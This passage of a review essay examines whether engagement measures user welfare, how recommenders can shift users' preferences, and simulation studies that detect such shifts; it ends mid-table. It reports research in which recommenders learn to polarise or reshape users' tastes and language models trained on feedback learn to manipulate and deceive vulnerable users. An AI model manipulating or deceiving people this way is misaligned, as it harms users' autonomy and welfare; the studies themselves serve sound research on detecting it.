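| Above 0.8 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

In the first four rows, each increase in engagement makes the user worse off. A platform that runs experiments and keeps whatever lengthens sessions would see engagement rise steadily until people suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero utility.

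In this model, the platform can't detect the problem from session lengths, however much data it collects. A session's length is the sum of two independent waiting times, one governed by q and the other by p, so swapping the two values leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, people stay for five items on average and gain 1. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.75, they still stay for five items on average, but they gain 7.

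The model also partly supports the retention argument. Since users can stay away, no visit leaves them worse off on average than their next best option, though a platform that maximises session length leaves them no better off either. This minimum level of welfare is lower when the alternatives are worse. If the alternative were worth 0.5 instead of 1, the session length that leaves the user with no gain would double from 6 items to 12. The minimum also holds only if users estimate the value of a visit accurately, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume. People who underestimate how long they will stay could keep coming back at a loss.

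But moreish content may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that as p rises, the value of an item also rises, from 3 to 3 + 2p. Utility then increases with engagement until sessions reach three items, where it peaks at 5. Beyond that, utility falls as engagement rises, and it is back to zero at maximum engagement, about 9.5 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to welfare on such a platform only up to three items per session, and the metric alone doesn't show where that point is.

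Engagement and utility can diverge even without an impulsive self. One clear instructional video may answer a question, for a gain of 4 (v = 5, q = 0), while a series of four vaguer ones might bring a gain of 0.5 each, or 2 in total. Viewers of the series act sensibly at every step, since continuing is always better than leaving, yet they watch four times as much for half the benefit. Because nobody showed them the better video, their choices reveal only that they preferred the next video in the series to closing the app. This seems to me the more basic weakness of the identity claim, because it does not depend on contested psychology.

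Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement still comes close to maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05, every item's value is within 0.1 of 3, and the best policy produces sessions of ten items, their bound limits the loss to about 2.2, out of a utility of roughly 20. So the evidence claim can be true, but whether it is depends on facts about the content that engagement data don't contain.

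Large platforms may not meet these conditions. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and more alike across people than considered judgements. This makes them easier to predict, so an algorithm trained to predict behaviour will tend to favour content that triggers them. Lerman proposes this as a framework for research and doesn't measure the size of the effect. Content creators may add to the problem. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who respond to engagement-based ranking with tricks that raise engagement but make users worse off. If all users are alike, the tricks increase until user welfare falls to zero, and random recommendations would be at least as good for users as engagement-based ranking. With two types of user, either method can be better.

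It also matters which behaviour the platform counts. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so the number of visitors provides information that session length doesn't. If sessions get longer while fewer people come, the content has probably become harder to stop consuming. This gives the long-run claim some support. But *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) assumes that the reflective self decides whether to engage with each recommendation and the impulsive self decides for how long, which would mean the platform could trust clicks but not watch time. The reverse may sometimes be true, as when someone clicks on a lurid headline on impulse and then closes the page in disgust.

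### Do surveys replace the premise?

An obvious alternative to inferring welfare from engagement is to ask people. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, a 2025 Google paper by Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, studies a large commercial platform that asks users to rate an item they recently consumed from one to five. The paper compares the ratings from more than two million interactions with how much of each item the user had finished. Higher ratings went with higher completion on average, but people who had finished the same share of an item often gave very different ratings. If the ratings can be trusted, this is direct evidence against the claim that engagement equals welfare.

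Only about 2 percent of people respond to a survey, and only one in several thousand interactions comes with a rating. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict the probability that a user would give an item a four or a five. They multiplied this probability by the engagement reward and trained the recommender on the product.

Simple multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase the satisfying kind. A stricter rule worked better. If the predicted probability was below 0.75, the item earned nothing, and otherwise the multiplication applied as before. Suppose the engagement reward is minutes watched:

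| Video | Minutes watched | Predicted chance of a 4 or 5 | Reward, simple rule | Reward, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and excellent | 5 | 0.95 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Long and decent | 20 | 0.80 | 16 | 16 |
| Long and doubtful | 25 | 0.70 | 17.5 | 0 |

The videos are made up, but the two rules come from the paper. The strict rule removes the doubtful video, which would otherwise have won. But the long, decent video still gets over three times the reward of the excellent short one. Once an item passes the threshold, its reward depends mostly on engagement, so the rule keeps the premise that more watching is better for the items that pass.

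In a live test that lasted over a month, satisfied engagement rose by 0.23 percent and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93 percent, compared with a version that used engagement alone. These figures again rest on predicted ratings, though a separate model with different inputs made the predictions. In the actual survey answers, five-star ratings rose by 0.48 percent and ratings of one or two stars fell by 1.89 percent. Dislikes fell by 1.11 percent, even though the researchers hadn't trained the system on them. The changes are small, but the experiment altered only one of several components that propose videos. The results suggest that the surveys contain information about people's experience that engagement data lacks.

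Surveys also assume that a rating measures how good the item was for the person. But someone might honestly give every item five stars and still have spent too long on them that evening. Predicting ratings for people who ignore surveys requires the further assumption that they feel the way similar people who answer do. This is doubtful, since most of the answers were favourable, and Christakopoulou and colleagues suspect that users prefer to respond about items they liked. They gave extra weight to unfavourable answers so the model wouldn't predict that everything is satisfying.

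Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a more modest use of surveys, to find out what kind of content a platform has and so how far to trust its engagement data. The platform would ask users about whole sessions and check whether those who stayed longer report a better time. In the earlier example of two platforms with identical session lengths, reported utility would keep rising with session length on the good platform but eventually fall on the other. A fairly small sample could show the difference, provided the answers come from the reflective self.

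### By whose tastes?

So far the user's considered preferences have stayed the same, and the problem has been to find out what they are. If the recommender changes them, knowing them perfectly at every moment is no longer enough to judge the user's welfare.

To see why, suppose the recommender repeatedly shows the RecSim NG user who is interested in cooking the same good video, and each viewing moves the user's taste a tenth of the remaining distance towards it. After 50 viewings, the taste has almost reached the video's position. Welfare can be scored as minus the distance between taste and video, the rule Mladenov and colleagues used for their artificial users in 2020.

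| Video shown 50 times | Score by the original taste | Score by the final taste |
|---|---|---|
| Baking clip | −1 | 0 |
| Satire on food prices | −2 | 0 |
| Pastry masterclass | −3 | 0 |

The baking clip is clearly best when judged by the user's original taste. All three clips get the highest possible score, 0, when judged by the final taste, so the user ends up approving of whatever the recommender settles on.

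In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in general. They give a person a different reward function for each cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. The same event can then get several scores, and a designer has to decide which of them count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding and try them on small examples.

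In one example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the idea at first and rates it at −100. Once he sees them, he becomes a believer and rates seeing more at +100. If the recommender stops, he returns to his original view. In another example, which comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he will dislike the life once he is living it.

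| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Expose Bob? | Push Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Yes | No |
| Final | The person at the end, judging every step | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| Initial | The person at the start, judging every step | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | No | No |
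| Myopic | The person now, judging only the next step | No | Yes |
| Privileged | One self that the designer selects | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each of which must find the result at least as good as having no system | No | No |

Over ten steps of exposure, Bob's real-time total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. His final self would value the same ten steps at 1,000, and his initial self at −1,000.

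Most people will side with the initial Bob. But following the initial Derek's preferences would mean keeping him in a life he has come to dislike. Using initial preferences can also lock people into them. If Bob had been a believer when the system first learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and would even win him back if he changed his mind. Under the final objective, the best plan for Derek is an odd one: keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop, so that the Derek who looks back again admires poets.

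Judging by the preferences a person would have had otherwise seems an attractive compromise, because it allows for normal growth and gives the recommender no credit for tastes it created. It needs a baseline, however, and it is unclear what "otherwise" means for someone on a video site. They might have seen a chronological feed, a bestseller list or no site at all. For an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues took as their baseline what a site ranked by upvotes would show, and they call that choice somewhat arbitrary. The method also rules out crediting a system for improving people beyond what they'd have become alone, which is the purpose of a good teacher. (Some researchers have built measures of "safe" preference shifts on such baselines.)

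Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids doing anything that any of a person's possible selves would consider harmful, so a single self can veto any action. Doing nothing always passes this test, and in Bob's case it is the only option that does. A recommender can hardly follow this rule, since almost anything it shows will influence someone in a way that one of their possible selves would reject.

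Long-horizon recommenders already implement one of these answers, the real-time objective. Each click reflects the tastes the user has at that moment, so maximising total clicks over a session means pursuing the objective that turns Bob into a believer. Policies that maximise total engagement in RecSim do the same. A designer might reply that tastes are part of the simulated user's state, so a single reward function can take them into account. Carroll and colleagues answer that such a function either is the real-time objective under another name or leaves open how to weigh the user's different selves.

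Carroll and colleagues' analysis also complicates the long-run claim. A longer horizon discourages a recommender from changing users in ways that eventually reduce engagement, but it makes the problem worse when the changes increase engagement. In their clickbait example, a myopic recommender always chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead shows news because clickbait would erode users' trust. The chocolate and kale environment rests on the same idea. In Bob's case, however, exposing him doesn't increase total reward over two steps but does over three. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple class of cases with two possible selves. If the changed self can yield a higher long-run average reward than the original ever could, a real-time recommender with a long enough horizon will always bring about the change.

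One more example suggests that even a cleverer formula would not get all the cases right. An AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but nudges make her energetic, and then she favours them. Many people would approve of the trainer, or at least hesitate. Yet Carroll and colleagues gave Diana's case the same numbers, actions and transitions as Bob's, so any formula that uses only these must treat the two alike. The cases differ in what the numbers stand for, which such a formula cannot reflect. A simulated user whose tastes are coordinates has the same limitation. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive optimum when preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of what is optimal.

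### Sour grapes and changed selves

Philosophers have worked on the same problem without recommenders in mind, and Carroll and colleagues review some of their answers. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster examined what he called adaptive preferences, which change without the person intending it. The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A listener whose feed no longer includes jazz, and who gradually stops missing it, may be in a similar position, and a satisfaction survey would not reveal the problem. Still, dismissing every preference that adapts to circumstances would be too hasty, and the philosopher D. W. Bruckner published a defence of adaptive preferences in 2009.

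L. A. Paul argues that people have no rational basis for choosing experiences that will change who they are, because the self that chooses and the self that lives with the result have different standards. Richard Pettigrew replied in 2019 that people can take a weighted average of what their different selves want. For instance, if doing nothing is worth 0 to both Bobs, exposing him is wrong exactly when the original Bob has more than half the weight. Paul was not convinced. Carroll and colleagues consider the proposal a significant step, but note that it's unclear how to choose the weights and that someone who reconsiders them at every decision may end up with inconsistent plans.

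Two further proposals deal with influence from outside, which is closer to what a recommender does. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge can pass this test by changing the person who judges, and suggested that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. For the cooking fan who has watched the satire 50 times, those viewings are better than 50 of the baking clip by the new taste but worse by the old one, so the satire passes Paul and Sunstein's test and fails Pettigrew's. An experimenter can quickly run both tests on a simulated user, because both tastes can be read directly, but has to decide on other grounds which result to call welfare.

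## Can a simulation detect a recommender that changes what users want?

A platform can't observe its users' tastes directly, so a detector of preference shifts has to work from the platform's logs. The platform also has no record of the true tastes to check the detector against. Simulated users make this check possible because the researcher knows their tastes. The researcher can hide those tastes from the detector, have it estimate them from clicks, and compare the estimates with the true tastes. Simulated users who serve this purpose are ground-truth users.

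### Why would a recommender change tastes?

A recommender can change what people want without being programmed to, as long as some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. A taste may be easier to satisfy because there is more content for it, because the people who have it feel more strongly, or because their choices are easier to predict.

Suppose a user clicks at most 0.5 times per step with their present taste, but would click 0.8 times per step with a different one. Five steps of unusual slates would change the user's taste, but the user would click only 0.2 times per step during them. The recommender would lose 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 clicks over those five steps, then gain an extra 0.3 per step, recovering the loss by the tenth step. A myopic policy never shows the unusual slates, because the first one gets fewer clicks than the usual slate. Over 100 steps, however, changing the user's taste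 yields 77 clicks, compared with 50 under the ordinary policy.

The learning algorithm doesn't need a concept of taste to learn that changing users' tastes can increase clicks. Such a change appears in its data only as a higher click rate later on.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) argue in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning to predict its users better, or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. They call any change that an algorithm causes in its own future data "auto-induced distributional shift". They don't consider all such shift bad, since a good collision alarm also changes its own data by preventing collisions. An incentive to cause shift can also exist without having any effect. An algorithm that looks only one step ahead will normally not learn to exploit this incentive, and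 the paper investigates what might cause it to do so.

They simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has some interest in each article type, and a loyalty that determines how often such users visit. When a user arrives, the recommender picks the article for the top position, and two things change:

new loyalty = loyalty + 0.03 × interest in the top article

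new interest in the top article's type = interest + 0.003

The program then rescales the user's interests so that they don't all grow without limit. Interest in the top article's type rises whether or not the user clicked that article.

The recommender was a small neural network that learned only to predict the next click. In some runs, Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. They trained 20 networks side by side, each with its own users, and every ten steps replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. The goal was still accurate prediction, but a network whose earlier choices had made its users more predictable scored better, so the procedure was more likely to copy it.

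With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, typically ending up as a single type within a few hundred steps. The extra shift appeared only in networks with accuracy above 60 percent, and less accurate networks caused less shift than they did without population-based training.

Krueger and colleagues emphasise that the update rules in this world guarantee some shift "by construction". They found that a routine change to the training method can increase the shift without any change to the goal, which makes a short horizon a less reliable safeguard than it seems. In a simpler test without a recommender, an ordinary reinforcement learner set to ignore all future rewards still learned far-sighted behaviour in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a particular starting point. They also tried moving the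 networks between sets of users, so that no network could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) used the same news site to test a training method that removes the incentive to manipulate preferences. They found that removing this incentive doesn't guarantee safety if the users are unstable. This is consistent with the update rules, under which any article in the top position increases interest in its type, even if the recommender gains nothing from the change. Inspecting what a policy is rewarded for is therefore not enough to find preference shifts, and someone has to estimate what happens to the users.

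### Polarise first, satisfy later

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied the incentive for a long-horizon recommender of political news to change users' interests. In their causal diagram, a recommendation affects the next click directly, as the designer intends, but it may also affect the user's hidden interests and, through them, later clicks. They call it user tampering when a policy raises its reward by changing those interests.

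Hidden interests matter because identical clicks can have different causes. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appeared in the photos. The recommender has the same record for both students, but only the first is likely to click on an article about federal politics.

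They also give a precise test, under which a policy exploits tampering if its recommendations sometimes differ from those of a policy trained the same way in a world where recommendations can't affect later preferences. This comparison is the frozen-interests experiment that would have separated the two sources of SlateQ's gains.

The simulated recommender recommends 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five kinds of user. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever a left-wing user is recommended a right-wing article, their chance of clicking left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, though the chance can't rise above 75 percent. Left-wing articles have the same effect on right-wing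 users' chance of clicking right-wing articles, while centrists don't react to either.

An example with a made-up constant factor of 1.1 shows why this rewards polarisation. Showing the strong-left user 30 left-wing articles brings 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If the first seven articles are right-wing instead, they bring less than one click in total, but they raise the user's chance of clicking a left-wing article to the 75 percent limit. The other 23 articles, all left-wing, then bring about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

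The trained policy behaved accordingly. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their politics. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked, and from then on mostly left-wing ones. It did the opposite with right-wing users and showed centrists centrist articles. The same three phases appeared with four kinds of user that were not part of the training. Kasirzadeh and Evans infer tampering from this pattern, which is hard to explain otherwise, since the policy kept showing articles that users' earlier clicks suggested they would ignore.

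Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the policy with a crude alternative, which recommends at random for the first third of the session, then sticks to whichever source has done best, and it received similar rewards. They find this worrying because training kept producing the polarising policy although a nearly equal one was available. But the comparison isn't clean, because the alternative, as they acknowledge, also polarises a little by accident. Its random phase shows a left-wing user about three right-wing articles, which with a factor of 1.1 would raise the chance of a click from 40 to 53 percent.

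Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed the polarising effect. They took it from field research in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people more partisan, and they call their version greatly simplified. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm finds and uses such an effect if it exists. They chose a basic form of reinforcement learning because it provably converges on the best policy in a small world like this one, and they left open whether the less predictable methods that large platforms use would find the same strategy.

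### Estimating tastes from clicks

In both studies, the researchers could see the shifts because they had programmed the simulated users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to detect shifts without direct access to users' tastes. They wanted a method that a platform could apply to a new policy before deploying it, using only the platform's logs.

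In their ground truth, each user's taste is a direction on a circle, measured in degrees, and so is each item's character. Items are spread evenly around the circle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between taste and item, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Users start with tastes near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°.

The choice model is a logit, the same family of formula as in RecSim's sample environments:

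chance of picking an item ∝ its share of the slate × e^(β × engagement).

The number β determines how consistently users follow their tastes. Here it varies with the taste, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. If a perfect match and its exact opposite are equally common on the slate, a user at 80° is about 7 times as likely to pick the match, and a user at 270° is about 3,000 times as likely. Some tastes are therefore much easier to satisfy. When the slate covers the circle evenly, the formula gives an average engagement per step of 0.45 at 80° and 0.86 at 270°.

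Users' tastes also change, by a rule that Carroll and colleagues adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their preferences. Users expect future slates to contain more of whatever is most common in the current one. They then tend to adopt what Carroll and colleagues call more "convenient" preferences, which would bring them more engagement from such slates. Users don't give up their old tastes easily, because the formula gives a weight of 0.9 to engagement as judged by the present taste and 0.1 to engagement as judged by the new one, but a feed dominated by one kind of content still gradually shifts their tastes towards it.

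The detector is a neural network. Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each, which contained only slates and choices, and used 7,500 for training and the rest for checking. After each step, the network outputs a belief about the user's taste, which is a probability for every direction the taste could have. Because the histories don't record tastes, the training uses the choice model to predict the user's next choice from the belief and the next slate, then compares the prediction with what the user picked. If the choice model is right, a belief that predicts choices well should also describe tastes well.

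The trained network can then simulate how users would respond to a policy that nobody has deployed. The new policy produces a slate, the network predicts the user's choice, the program adds both to the history, and the cycle repeats. Averaging many runs forecasts how a whole population's tastes would develop.

The network estimated tastes on histories held out from training almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true equations. It also forecast well how tastes would spread under a random recommender. It was somewhat worse at reconstructing what a particular user's taste would have become if a different recommender had been used from the start.

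### What counts as a safe shift?

Forecasting how people's tastes will change doesn't establish whether the change is bad. As the last section explained, people disagree about which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues try to address this by specifying some changes in taste they are willing to trust, called "safe shifts", and treating large departures from them as suspect. They accept that this will penalise some harmless policies.

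Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. The first is the user's initial tastes, a baseline they describe as very crude because people's tastes change anyway. The second is meant to represent natural change. Ideally, it would be how a user's tastes would develop if they could see everything on offer and decide freely what to consume. No data on such users exist, so Carroll and colleagues substitute the tastes that users would develop under a random recommender.

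Each item that a user picks then gets three scores: its engagement judged by the user's current taste, by the initial taste, and by the taste the user would have had at that moment under random recommendations. In this world a random recommender lets tastes drift towards 80°. Here is how the scoring treats two perfectly satisfied users, with all tastes at their typical values:

| User | By current taste | By initial taste (130°) | By taste under a random recommender (80°) | Sum |
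|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to 270°, picks an item at 270° | 1 | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.75 |
| Still at 130°, picks an item at 130° | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 2.64 |

The sum distinguishes the two users without a special rule about which direction is good, whereas engagement by current taste is the same for both.

### Did the detector work?

Carroll and colleagues first tested the scores themselves, without the neural network. They trained policies directly on the ground-truth users and scored them by the users' true tastes. "Penalised" policies learned to maximise the sum of the three scores, and the others maximised engagement by current taste alone. The figures are totals per session, averaged over 1,000 sessions:

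| Score | Myopic | Long-horizon | Penalised myopic | Penalised long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current taste | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By taste under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon policy scored highest on engagement alone, with 7.49 against 5.71 for the myopic policy. It did so by moving users far from where they began and concentrating them in one region of the circle. The myopic policy moved them the same way, but less strongly. When the two baselines are also counted, the long-horizon policy scores 6.33 and the myopic policy 9.69.

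The penalised long-horizon policy scored highest, at 16.05, as expected of the policy trained to maximise this sum, and its users stayed much closer to both baselines. But engagement by current taste fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent, which put it below the myopic policy. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though few platforms would agree. Some of the lost engagement, however, was available only because the unpenalised policy had made its users easier to satisfy, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

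A platform couldn't run this experiment, because it requires the users' true tastes. It would have to train new policies on the simulator that it had learned from its logs, and use the same simulator to score them. Carroll and colleagues tested this too, for the long-horizon policies. Because their users were simulated, they could compare the estimated sums with the true ones:

| Long-horizon policy | Trained on | Estimated sum | True sum |
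|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | Ground-truth users | 8.91 | 6.33 |
| Unpenalised | Learned simulator | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| Penalised | Ground-truth users | 14.87 | 16.05 |
| Penalised | Learned simulator | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The penalised policy trained entirely in the simulator did almost as well on the ground-truth users as the one trained on them, which is the paper's most encouraging result. However, the simulator overestimated the scores of both unpenalised policies, giving one 7.17 when its true score was 3.36. It still correctly ranked both penalised policies far above them.

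Carroll and colleagues conclude that the estimates preserve the ranking. The estimates do order penalised and unpenalised policies correctly, but they reverse the order of the two penalised policies. Those two differ only slightly, and a detector with errors of this size can be trusted only with large differences. It's unclear whether it would have detected that the ordinary long-horizon policy does worse than the myopic one, because the true gap is 3.36 and the estimate for the long-horizon policy was too high by 2.58. The table of estimates doesn't include the myopic policy.

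The worst estimate is also wrong in an awkward place. For the unpenalised policy that had trained in the simulator, the three parts were as follows:

| Part of the score | Estimated | True |
|---|---|---|
| By current taste | 6.49 | 6.40 |
| By initial taste | −0.80 | −1.24 |
| By taste under a random recommender | 1.48 | −1.83 |

Nearly all of the error is in the last row. The simulator's figure for engagement by current taste was almost exactly right, and a platform could compare that figure with people's behaviour after launch most easily. The last row depends on what these users would have become with a recommender they never had. A platform could pass every check on its users' actual choices and still be badly wrong about that. To find out, it would need to give random recommendations to a comparable group for long enough.

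### What the designers put in

The detector was tested under favourable conditions. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose the setup "such that an RL system would act on its incentives to manipulate preferences" (RL is reinforcement learning), and that not every real setting will have this property. The peaks at 80° and 270° create most of the incentive. If β were the same all around the circle and content were evenly spread, no taste would be easier to satisfy than any other, and a recommender would have no reason to prefer users at 270°. The recommender also had an easier task than a real one, because it chose among only six slates and was given estimates of its users' tastes to speed up training.

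The result also depends on the most profitable taste lying on the far side of the circle from where users would drift by themselves. Suppose the peaks were swapped, so that users at 80° were the most predictable. A long-horizon policy would then have a reason to push everyone towards 80°, where they would drift anyway under a random recommender. This pushing would presumably get a good score, although the policy would be exploiting the same incentive. The method measures differences from a baseline, so it can detect manipulation only if the policy pushes users somewhere the baseline would not lead them.

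Carroll and colleagues also gave the detector the formula by which users choose. They argue that some such assumption is almost unavoidable, because the network has to infer unobserved tastes and how they change. Without a fixed link between tastes and clicks, too many explanations would fit the same clicks. For example, someone who clicks on a bit of everything may have a weak taste for one thing or a broad taste for many. Even with the right formula, different beliefs about tastes can imply the same choices, though this caused no trouble in their experiments.

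They did test a somewhat wrong formula by giving the network incorrect values of β. Its estimates of tastes were still close to those of the exact calculation, though larger errors in β made them worse. A wrong formula also predicted choices less well, so a platform might notice the mistake and correct it. But this check can't detect a wrong formula that predicts choices just as well as the right one.

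The logs were also unusually informative. In half of the histories, the recommender had picked at random among slates that each concentrated on some part of the circle. In the other half, 80 percent of the time it had shown an even mix, which is what the random baseline shows. The network's training data therefore included users' responses to almost everything, including something very close to the baseline it would later have to simulate. Real logs are seldom so varied, and this lack of variety also makes reweighting fail.

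Carroll and colleagues chose to treat the two baselines as safe and to weight the three scores equally. They say the sum of the scores is a better stand-in for value than any one score, and compare using it to hedging a bet.

These conditions are reasonable for a first test, but they limit what follows from it. The experiments support the claim that a detector can find large preference shifts from clicks alone if users change in roughly this way, the choice formula is about right and the logs are varied. Carroll and colleagues didn't test whether recommenders now in use make real people's tastes easier to satisfy, and they write that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". The crowding of simulated users on one side of the circle is not evidence that real recommenders do this, because the researchers designed the circle so that crowding would happen. Kasirzadeh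 and Evans similarly say that their own simulation shows tampering can occur but reveals less about how it would look on a real platform.

### Criticism and later work

The random recommender has drawn the most direct criticism. According to *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), the idea of penalising the wrong kind of shift is promising "but the execution is lacking". The objection is that some people welcome a change in their tastes. Someone may join a music service hoping to learn to enjoy opera. A random feed might never get them there, so a recommender that succeeded would look suspicious. The paper argues that only a person's meta-preferences, their preferences about what to prefer, can separate welcome shifts from manipulative ones. This seems right to me. Better estimates of tastes wouldn't solve the problem, because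 the three scores contain no information about whether the listener wanted to become an opera fan.

The random baseline also leaves open the earlier question of what "otherwise" means, because a random feed can shape users' tastes too. On a site full of outrage, random recommendations would steadily expose users to outrage, and the resulting tastes would count as natural.

The general approach has persisted despite these objections. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose a similar test for AI systems in general. It compares how preferences develop under a new policy and a baseline policy, and limits both the total shift and the shift at each step. They don't offer a universal baseline because they think the right one depends on a person's culture and stage of life.

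They also distinguish several layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal identity to lasting values. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users have just one taste, which explains their next choice. A detector of this kind would classify someone who clicks on gossip for a week as changed, even if what they care about stayed the same. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that what they call preferences doesn't capture long-term ones well.

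A policy may also manipulate only a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with the rest.

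Average scores would be poor at detecting that. If a recommender treated 98 percent of its users as well as the best penalised policy does (a score of 16.05) and the other 2 percent as badly as the worst unpenalised one (3.36), its average would be 15.80. The drop of 0.25 is smaller than the error in any of the four estimated sums above, so the detector would need to measure the users who moved furthest as well as the average.

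Some newer simulations measure changes in taste by asking the simulated users directly, which requires no formula linking tastes to clicks. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 language-model users browsed a film site that recommended only action and horror. After 5, 20 and 50 pages, the researchers had them rate 500 randomly selected films. Ratings for the two genres tended to rise, especially after more than 20 pages, while very different genres generally received lower ratings. The researchers present the result as a replication of a known effect of repeated exposure, and say that it needs further validation on other data.

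All of these tests depend on how the simulated users respond to what they see. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reviews earlier simulations of recommenders and notes that modelling choices critically shape their outcomes. One such choice is whether users can resist the recommender's influence. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to keep their innate preferences from changing much. Carroll and colleagues' users can't do this, because they must pick something from every slate and they adjust their tastes to what they expect to see next.

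## Do different models of the user give different verdicts?

Any rule for how simulated users' tastes change is a guess about people, and psychology supports more than one. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) turned three well-known psychological effects into equations and tested each kind of simulated user with the same recommenders. Depending on the rule, the same recommender fixed a user's taste on a single item, made it swing back and forth, or had no lasting effect on it.

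### Three rules from psychology

Mere exposure means people come to like what they encounter often. In one experiment with pictures of invented products, each extra viewing raised ratings by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Operant conditioning means people do more of what turned out well and less of what turned out badly. Most of the evidence for it is about animals' behaviour, so applying it to people's preferences is an extrapolation. Hedonic adaptation means people return to their usual level of happiness after a change. In one study, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between 10 and 60 seconds into the song.

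In the equations, a user's taste is a list of numbers π, and each item is a list v of the same length. The user's rating of an item is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of change.

- Mere exposure: new π = π + γ(v − π)
- Operant conditioning: new π = π + γ · |s| · (v − π) after a pleasant surprise, or π + γ · |s| · (−v − π) after a disappointment
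- Hedonic adaptation: new π = π + γ(b − π), where b is the user's fixed baseline taste

The surprise s compares the latest rating with an average of earlier ones, in which recent ratings count most. An arctangent function keeps it between −1 and 1. (The printed formula subtracts in the wrong order and can exceed 1. The description in words requires rating minus expectation, scaled to fit.)

Take the cooking fan from the RecSim NG example, whose taste is (1, 0), and show this user the satire on food prices at (1, 2). The rating is 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1. With γ = 0.1, one viewing has these effects:

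| Rule | Further assumption | New taste | Next rating of the satire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | None | (1, 0.2) | 1.4 |
| Operant conditioning | User expected a rating of 0, so s = 0.5 | (1, 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Operant conditioning | User expected a rating of 2, so s = −0.5 | (0.9, −0.1) | 0.7 |
| Hedonic adaptation | Baseline taste is (2, 0) | (1.1, 0) | 1.1 |

The same video raises the user's interest in politics, lowers it, or leaves it unchanged. The disappointed user also loses some interest in cooking, because the satire was partly about food.

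Curmei and colleagues then simulated long sequences of recommendations, with 1,000 items in two dimensions and 5,000 in eight. One recommender always showed the same item and another always showed the item with the highest predicted rating. A third, called softmax, picked items at random, with an adjustable bias towards those with higher predicted ratings.

| Recommender | Mere exposure | Operant conditioning | Hedonic adaptation |
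|---|---|---|---|
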